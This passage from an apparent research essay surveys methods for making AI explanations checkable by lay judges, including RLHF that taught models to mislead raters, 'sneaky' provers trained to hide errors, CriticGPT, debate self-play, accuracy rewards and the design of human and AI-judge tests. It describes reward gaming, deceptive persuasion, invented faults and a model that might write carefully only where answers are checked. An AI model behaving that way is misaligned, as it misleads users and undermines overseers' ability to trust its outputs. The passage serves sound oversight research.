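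Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. It could score an argument only on whether it sounded good, so H − F was probably close to zero and accuracy added almost nothing to the reward.

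Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with complete passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing their endings. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either.

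This criticism doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after Wen's training. But a developer would normally give the reward model the material it needs to recognise a correct answer, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what RLHF usually does. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and say it has affected real products trained on users' feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

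### Training against a model that tries to deceive

One alternative is to give the judge practice with deceptive explanations. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the interactive proofs described earlier into a training method. A prover always argues for "yes", even when that is wrong, and earns a reward when the verifier agrees. The verifier earns a reward for being right. Both can earn their rewards when the right answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover has to deceive the verifier to earn its own.

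The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to it. Any message the prover sends more often when the answer is "no" then helps the verifier reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as "accept only a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall", and the prover's best reply is to supply a real path whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, without knowing which problem it will face, the game settles only on complete and sound methods of proof.

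The researchers tried this on images made of 100 coloured squares. The verifier had to decide whether an image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where to look. After training, the prover gave the location of the plus sign if there was one. If there wasn't, it gave the location of the most similar pattern, and the verifier rejected it. They then stopped training the verifier but kept training a prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim.

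### School maths with a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions to school maths problems. Their prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family. Their main verifier was a much smaller one, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Training went through several rounds:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples that provers had written in earlier rounds.
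2. The prover wrote new solutions, with random instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The new solutions became training material for the next verifier, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

The tricks became subtler in later rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two of the sneaky solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer for the father's age is 45. The first-round solution correctly says that Shawna is 9, but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The third-round solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, and gets 15 for Shawna and 75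 for her father. All its arithmetic is right, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

To find out whether people could check the solutions too, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one. Everyone saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so a person who accepted everything would have scored 50%. After dropping four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had nearly 16,000 judgments.

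They also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. People made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as they had before this training. With the helpful prover, people got better at judging solutions over the rounds and ended up about as accurate as they had been at the start, while the prover became much better at maths.

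The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". A later paper reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's ordinary errors rather than solutions designed to mislead. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged solutions from the sneaky prover and got worse at spotting the errors over successive rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. But anyone who uses this method also trains a sneaky prover, which may get better at fooling people as it gets better at fooling a small verifier.

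The size of the verifier matters too. When the verifier was trained with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover produced rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although they may just not have found the right settings.

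If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, a verifier can also learn to score them by style without looking for errors, much as jurors can rely on an expert's manner. This happened when the researchers used a different reward that put more weight on whether the prover gave the right kind of answer for its role. The two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart by surface features, and the verifier became harder to fool only in some rounds.

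Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover without the roles, rewarding it only for high scores from the verifier, as RLHF does with a reward model. In each round the prover eventually learned to score highly with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those answers made it harder to fool, but people in the pilot didn't become noticeably better at judging the solutions.

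### Letting a second model write the explanation

The legibility tax might exist only because a model uses the same text to find the answer and to explain it. The steps that most help the model may not be ones a reader can follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the model's working alone and training another model to turn it into a proof. They also warned that training a model to make its working look good could teach the model to hide its intentions.

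In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrote its solutions and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing a verifier. A "sneaky" translator was given the correct answer and had to write convincing solutions that reached a different one.

Their definition of checkable is more precise than the everyday one. Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution and v the verifier's verdict, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The prover is checkable if some verifier meets both of these conditions:

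- **Completeness:** if the answer in π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every possible text z whose answer is wrong, v(x, z) = 0.

Kirchner's version of completeness also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee removed that requirement because a model can fail on some problems and still write good proofs for the rest.

Their theorem covers a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. In this game, the players are in equilibrium, meaning none of them can gain by changing strategy, if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and both conditions hold. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it always keeps the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is completely different from the solver's.

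The theorem gives limited assurance because its proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, which could work out every answer itself and ignore the explanation. The conditions are hard to meet only for a verifier too weak to solve the problems, and the theorem doesn't show that such a verifier can meet them.

Kim and Lee trained the system on school maths problems, using small and fairly old models, and tested it on 1,024 new problems:

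| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This is expected, because the translator was rewarded in training for copying the answer. The comparison may also overstate the improvement over the ordinary game, because the prover in that game had no chance to work through a problem before writing its proof.

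It is less clear whether the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. Over two rounds the translations became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier. But a translator can write a neat argument for a wrong answer, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time.

### Training critics to find faults

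Another approach is to leave the original answer unchanged and train a model to point out what is wrong with it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT.

One model was trained to critique code with RLHF from raters who already knew about a bug in the code. Programmers took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described it. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least some of the time. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the new model was trained to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the programmers had added the bug themselves, they could easily see whether a critique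 had found it.

One of CriticGPT's comments is an example of a critique that readers can check. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's address began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that somebody could get around this with a similar folder name. A reader can test this with "/safedir2", which is a different folder but would pass the check.

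CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without the special training, a model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

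CriticGPT also invented faults. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms and petty complaints, so the researchers added a setting that controls how many passages the critic comments on. Programmers who worked from CriticGPT's draft, removing bad comments and sometimes adding their own, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

False alarms matter because a critic that flags problems in everything may only make reviewers more sceptical. The two main test sets contained only faulty code, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would persuade a reviewer to reject a correct program.

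The reward could also encourage some false alarms. Raters knew about the bug they had planted, but they might not have been able to judge an obscure claim about another part of the program, so they could have mistaken an invented fault there for thoroughness.

### Training debaters against themselves

Critics and provers both need examples with known faults or known answers. Debate training can do without them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a small model debated copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't see. The training worked as follows:

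1. The model learned the basics from transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It wrote alternative speeches for the same side of the same question.
3. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and recorded how confident the judge was in that side at the end.
4. Training made the model more likely to write speeches that left the judge more confident.

As in ordinary RLHF, the model was rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its answer was right. But here the judge also heard an opponent with the same training.

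Judges were about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this stage. The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent, and the judge didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Showing the judge two trained consultants, one for each answer, didn't change this. The comparison supports the idea that having an opponent, and not just practice at arguing, improves the judge's accuracy.

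The judge was another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which was much more capable than the debaters but couldn't read the story. Before the researchers retrained it on people's decisions, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A person who understood less than the debaters might not have gained as much. The method also has debate's general problems, such as obfuscated arguments.

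### Paying for the judge's accuracy

A more direct solution is to reward an explanation for what it does to the judge's decisions. Suppose the model earns one point when the judge accepts a true claim, loses k points when the judge accepts a false one, and gets nothing when the judge rejects a claim. Its average reward per claim is

reward = p × H − k × (1 − p) × F

where p is now the share of claims that are true. The table applies this to the invented judge from the opening section, who accepted 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones without explanations, 90% and 70% with persuasive ones, and 90% and 20% with checkable ones. The figures are points per 100 claims.

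| | One point for every acceptance, 60 claims true | Accuracy reward, 60 true, k = 1 | Accuracy reward, 90 true, k = 1 | Accuracy reward, 90 true, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58 | 26 | 59 | 23 |
| Persuasive explanation | 82 | 26 | 74 | 11 |
| Checkable explanation | 62 | 46 | 79 | 61 |

A reward for acceptance alone is highest for the persuasive explanations, while the accuracy reward is highest for the checkable ones in every case. If 60 claims are true and k is 1, persuasion doesn't increase the accuracy reward, because it adds 12 acceptances of true claims and 12 of false ones.

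If 90 claims are true, persuasion adds 18 true acceptances and only 3 false ones, so it raises the model's score unless k, the penalty for each false acceptance, is at least 6. Checkable explanations may be harder to learn, so a model could learn only to persuade if persuasion earned 74 points and checkability offered only five more. Trainers can avoid this by raising k or by using equal numbers of true and false claims.

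When judges are too strict about accepting advice, as people were in Berger and colleagues' data, accepting more of it improves their decisions, so the reward can also favour persuasion.

To use this reward, the trainer has to know which claims are true. Otherwise, the trainer sees only that the judge accepted 82 claims with persuasive explanations and 62 with checkable ones, so the persuasive explanations look better. If the trainer asks people who have read the explanations which claims are true, those people will tend to mark as true the claims they accepted. The reward then no longer penalizes the model for false acceptances and becomes a reward for approval again.

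Random mistakes in the answer key do much less harm. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, k is 1, and the key is wrong about a random 10% of claims. The scores for no explanation, persuasive explanations and checkable explanations fall from 15, 10 and 35 to 12, 8 and 28, but their order stays the same. Mistakes that the trainer and the judge share are more dangerous, because a model can exploit them without being penalized.

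Rewarding a model only for reaching the known correct answer isn't enough to make its explanations checkable. Wen and colleagues also trained their models for correctness alone, ignoring approval. The models became more accurate, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than under RLHF. But the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. Kirchner's correctness-only prover had a similar problem because its training didn't reward it for being understood.

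A model can earn the accuracy reward without offering any evidence. Suppose it knows which claims are true and begins its explanations of those claims, and no others, with the word "clearly". A judge who learns this code will judge every claim correctly, and the model will earn the highest possible reward. But the judge can't check any of the claims, and a dishonest model could write "clearly" in front of a false one.

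Anil and colleagues saw this kind of failure when, for comparison, they trained a verifier with a prover that was rewarded only when the verifier was right. The verifier then accepted every false claim from another prover that tried to fool it. Keeping the accuracy reward but adding a sneaky prover to the training would make such codes less useful, because the sneaky prover would learn to copy them.

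### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Most of these methods require claims that the trainer already knows to be true or false, but people most need help with claims that nobody around them can settle. Researchers hope that a model trained to explain school maths clearly will also explain medical or political claims in a way people can check.

Kirchner and colleagues used only one collection of problems, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the training carries over to other subjects. They expect training on many subjects would help. They did find that solutions a small AI verifier could judge were also easier for people to judge. If that holds more widely, trainers won't need a person to read every explanation.

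The best evidence about whether this training carries over to new subjects comes from critic models. CriticGPT was trained mostly on code with planted bugs, but it also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, and most of that data was unrelated to code. People must still have been able to recognise these errors once a critique pointed them out, so this is evidence only about errors that were unfamiliar to the critic but that people could check.

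Planting faults could also make training possible in some subjects without an answer key. Even if nobody knows whether a long policy report is right, an expert can change one of its figures and know that the changed version contains an error. The original report can't serve as an example known to be correct, though, because it may have mistakes of its own. Planted faults can also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to spot and usually more serious than the bugs people had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

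Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise bad code. It was almost perfect on code from a model deliberately trained to write bad code, but did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own RLHF model. The detector isn't a training method, but its failure suggests that practice against a sneaky prover might not prepare a judge for misleading explanations that arise in other ways.

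Some claims may also have no checkable explanation. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify to someone else in words. Predicting whether a released prisoner will offend again, discussed earlier, is another example.

Trainers could still use the accuracy reward on old cases whose outcomes they know. A judge couldn't verify the prediction, but the model would get a higher reward for making the judge more willing to accept strong predictions than weak ones. This would improve the judge's decisions as long as new cases resemble the old ones and the model remains honest about how strong its evidence is.

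Without such cases, a model might carry over only the style of its checkable explanations. If asked about the prisoner, it could write five short, orderly steps that look like its solution to a maths problem. A reader who has learned that such steps are usually sound might accept the prediction more readily, even though the steps can't show whether it is right.

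## How should a model's explanations be tested on lay judges?

Training a model to write short, orderly steps may make its explanations easier to check, or may only make them look that way. A laboratory can test this by showing them to people who don't know the answers and recording which claims they accept.

### Choosing the claims

The laboratory needs claims whose truth it knows and the judges don't, such as solutions to maths problems or statements about a long document the judges haven't read. Half the claims should be false, so that the laboratory learns as much about how judges handle false claims as true ones, and a judge who accepts everything scores only 50%. The laboratory should tell every group of judges the same thing about how many claims are false, because people who expect most claims to be true will reasonably accept more of them.

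Some of the false claims should be the model's own mistakes, since ordinary users will encounter those. The laboratory should tell the model to defend others, to show what would happen if it tried to mislead people. The laboratory also has to confirm that these defences can fool somebody. In the New York University pilots on computer code, the dishonest consultants argued so badly that judges didn't need protection from them.

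The results will also depend on how much the judges already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. Among students the model disagreed with in that conversation, it persuaded 84% when its answer was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions where students felt least sure, it was about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones. A test that used only familiar subjects would therefore make explanations look safer than they are. Tests should cover both familiar and unfamiliar subjects and report the results separately.

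### Five kinds of help

Each judge sees the claims with one of these, chosen at random:

1. No help.
2. The model's bare answer, without reasons.
3. The model's usual explanation.
4. An explanation written to persuade.
5. An explanation written to be checked.

The group without help shows what people can do alone. The group given only the model's answer makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of knowing that answer, and the difference can be large. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the assistant argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of. After a conversation, 42% of students changed their minds, compared with 17% after a one-line hint.

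The persuasive version shows how much judges change their decisions when an explanation is written only to win their agreement. If the usual explanation produces the same pattern of decisions, it probably works by persuasion too.

All three explanations should be about the same length, because in Steyvers's experiment extra length alone made people more confident. If the checkable version needs 300 words, the others should get 300 too. Other features can also differ by accident. Marusich and colleagues kept length and reading level similar, but their most persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment didn't vary persuasiveness alone.

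Before the test, the laboratory should write down what a judge could check in each explanation of the fifth kind, and what the judge would find if the claim were false. Otherwise it could call an explanation checkable just because it worked in the test.

Across the study, each claim should be paired with every kind of help, so that no group of judges gets easier claims. But each judge should see only one kind, because a blatantly persuasive text might make them wary of the texts that follow.

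Judges shouldn't learn during the main test whether they were right. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, some students got this feedback after each conversation. By the last conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback taught students about the assistant's record, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of its explanations. People also seldom get feedback this quickly when they use AI for advice.

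### What to record

For every claim, the laboratory records whether the judge accepts it and how confident the judge is. Confidence can change a lot without a matching change in accuracy. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence on the questions they had felt least sure about rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The laboratory should record how long judges take, but a slow judge may be checking carefully or struggling with the text. It should therefore also log which documents judges open and what they search for. Anyone who rejects a claim should be asked to mark the wrong step, because a judge who dislikes the tone of a false proof may correctly reject it without finding the error.

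A week or so later, the same people should judge new claims without help. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves. They worry less about calculators, which make people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic but are highly reliable. Explanations could also improve people's judgment, since someone who has found the flaw in several probability arguments may spot the next one alone. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments rarely measure loss of skill. People who had help should be compared with the group that had none, because everyone may improve with practice.

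### What to report

The laboratory should report false acceptance, discrimination, acceptance bias and calibration separately for each kind of help. False acceptance is the most direct measure of harm, but a judge who rejects everything scores perfectly on it, so it means little without discrimination and acceptance bias. Calibration shows whether judges know when to ask someone else.

Some simpler measures are more popular but can mislead. Ratings of helpfulness are the easiest to collect. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated how often each assistant was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the assistant that had been right in the first four conversations and 4.0 to the one that had been wrong in all four. Yet in the fifth conversation these assistants persuaded nearly the same share of students, 90% and 89%. In Buçinca's experiment,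 people did best with the designs they rated least favorably.

The rate at which lay judges agree with the model has the same weakness as approval in RLHF, because it rises whether the judges accept more true claims or more false ones.

Berger and colleagues show that accepting more AI advice raises people's overall accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can lower it when the AI is less accurate. The same persuasive explanation could therefore pass a test of overall accuracy with a strong model and fail it with a weak one.

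### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Many researchers would like to replace these separate figures with a measure of "appropriate reliance", but they disagree about what that is. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view and two used the dominance view. The same behaviour can get quite different labels:

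| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
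| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view defines over-reliance using only the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions without seeing the AI's advice. The person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is wrong on 20 questions, and the person happens to give the same wrong answer on six of them. Under the traditional view, the person over-relied on the AI in 30% of the cases where it was wrong, even though they never saw its advice.

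The appropriateness view avoids this by counting only disagreements. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. In the example, they disagree on 38 questions. The person keeps the right answer on all 14 where the AI is wrong, and never switches on the 24 where the AI is right. The two resulting rates, 100% and 0%, correctly describe someone who ignores advice. They are also enough to calculate d′ and c for disagreements, so this view is compatible with the measures above.

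But researchers have to ask for an answer before they show the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Committing to an answer first can itself make people think harder, and ordinary chatbot users don't have to do it. A laboratory could add this step for only some judges and see whether it changes the results.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out a contradiction in the usual definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet most mistakes in such experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call relying on it too much.

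Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 claims. Half are calculations, where the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 20%. The other half are about local customs, where the AI is right 40% of the time and the person 60%. The best policy is to follow the AI only on the calculations, which gives 70 right answers. Always following the AI gives 60.

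Now suppose the person follows the AI in 70 disagreements, 35 of each kind, and gets 54 right. Somebody who also followed it 70 times, but chose all 50 calculations and only 20 of the customs, would get 66 right. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 10 points that the best policy gains over always following the AI:

reliance loss = (70 − 66) / (70 − 60) = 0.4

discrimination loss = (66 − 54) / (70 − 60) = 1.2

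The person follows the AI too often, but choosing the wrong occasions to follow it causes three times as much loss. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the law school questions from Bansal's experiment. People followed the AI a little too often, which caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general warnings to trust it less wouldn't have helped much.

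The weak point of this method is the "best policy". In the example, anyone can see which claims are calculations, but every law school question is different, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right on questions just like it. The main analysis therefore compared people with a decision-maker who knew, for each question in the data, whether to side with the person or the AI. This gives the largest possible estimate of the discrimination loss, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

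A perfectly rational reader also gains nothing from an explanation in this framework, because they have already learned everything they can from the question and the AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides measures that suit explanations better. It distinguishes the most that anyone could gain from an explanation, the part of this gain that people's own judgment doesn't already supply, and the actual effect of showing people the explanation. The proposed test measures only the actual effect. When that effect is small, a clearer version might help if the possible gain is large, but not if the possible gain is small too.

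### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose people accept 40% of false claims with the usual explanation, and the laboratory hopes that a checkable one will lower this to 30%. It wants an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a fall of this size, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgments of false claims it needs for each kind of help is about

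n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² = 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If each person judged one false claim, five groups would need 1,765 people. Having each person judge several is cheaper, but a trusting person will tend to accept many of them, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than ten from different people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of false claims per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With ten claims per person and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 670 judgments from 68 people. The total is 340 people, close to the average of 309 in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

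This sample can show that false acceptance fell, but the judges may just have become more sceptical. If they accept 80% of true claims with either explanation, d′ rises by 0.27. Detecting that rise takes about 790 independent judgments of false claims and another 790 of true claims in each group, before any correction for repeated judgments.

The laboratory also needs to test enough claims, because a checkable explanation may fully expose one error and not help with another. If the benefit varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test with only ten false claims would estimate the average benefit with a standard error of almost 5 points, however many people took part. It would have only about an even chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. Using 40 false claims, with each person judging ten of them, would halve the standard error.

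### Can AI models stand in for people?

A laboratory could run thousands of AI judges in an afternoon, so it may be tempted to test explanations on them instead of on people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how AI judges respond to explanations. Fourteen models that can read text and images were shown an image, a question and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The images included medical scans and charts. In the main set of 180 questions, 96 answers were wrong and 84 were right.

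The judges saw each answer alone or with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were step-by-step reasoning that the answering model produced with its answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, expert endorsement or threats.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
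| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |

Plain justifications made judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive explanations had nearly the same effect, at 12.5 points. The judges became much more willing to accept any answer, while the changes in d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, could be due to chance. On average, then, even the plain justifications only persuaded. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of this effect. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

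Generic explanations that fitted any question made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from another question made them much stricter, so the judges weren't just reacting to the presence of text. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges could answer 93% correctly themselves, persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%, so ignorance wasn't the whole problem either.

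Two judges were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain justifications, but its cut-off moved by about the same amount with generic text, so the reasons seem to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of questions, explanations made it accept more wrong answers. This effect was largest in the eight open models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so more capable judges may resist better. The commercial models also ran with their reasoning at the lowest setting, but asking judges to reason before their verdict didn't remove the effect.

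Only AI judges assessed these answers; four people rated the quality of the questions and explanations. One result suggests that people might respond differently. For some questions about objects in photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. This should have made the answer easier to check, but the AI judges rejected only 50.3% of wrong answers when they saw the box and a plain justification, compared with 57.5% when they saw the justification alone. In Vasconcelos's large mazes, people rejected wrong answers more often when a path was highlighted. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a laboratory that used only AI judges might discard a design that works for people.

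Experiments that gave people and AI judges the same material are another reason to be cautious about using AI judges in place of people. In Rahman's debates, AI judges were poor substitutes for the people they imitated. In Carro's, debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges.

Agreement looks better in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where 288 people and an AI judge compared pairs of arguments. The AI sided with the majority of people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. That gap slightly overstates the AI's advantage, because a majority is easier to match than an individual, and on average 65% of people were on the majority side. The study also measured which argument people preferred, so even an AI that predicted their preferences perfectly would not show whether people would notice a false claim.

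Experts can disagree with AI judges about which arguments are good. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared legal arguments by different models. Both ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so expert judgment is an imprecise standard.

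Researchers often try to justify AI stand-ins by showing that they reproduce the results of earlier human experiments, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". This evidence is weaker when the explanations are new, particularly if a model has trained against AI judges and learned their weaknesses. For this test, the stand-ins would have to reproduce how people's results differ across the five kinds of help, because an AI judge can match people's average acceptance rate and still be wrong about which explanation lowers it.

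AI judges are useful for preparing a test before people take it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), for example, uses simulated participants to improve a draft experiment. A laboratory could do the same to find ambiguous claims, or to narrow 50 ways of writing explanations down to three, which people should then judge.

### Claims without an answer key

Every measure in the test requires someone to know which claims are false. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of reliance also assume a single right answer that people either accept or reject, but a chatbot's reply may be only partly right. Researchers can often split such a reply into separate claims and test each one.

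Counting false acceptances doesn't work for everything people ask. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also consult language models about life choices and ethical questions, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the test can cover what the model says about salaries or notice periods, but it can't count false acceptances of the advice to leave.

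Testing is harder when the model knows more than the experts who would write the answer key, because the experts are then lay judges themselves. A laboratory could ask them about claims that will be settled later, such as the result of an experiment still in progress or a proof that a computer has yet to check. It could also plant errors in arguments that the experts already accept.

Both methods favour questions that somebody can eventually settle. The model's explanations may be less honest or harder to check on questions nobody can settle, and the test wouldn't detect this. A model that could recognise which questions have an answer key might even write carefully only on those.
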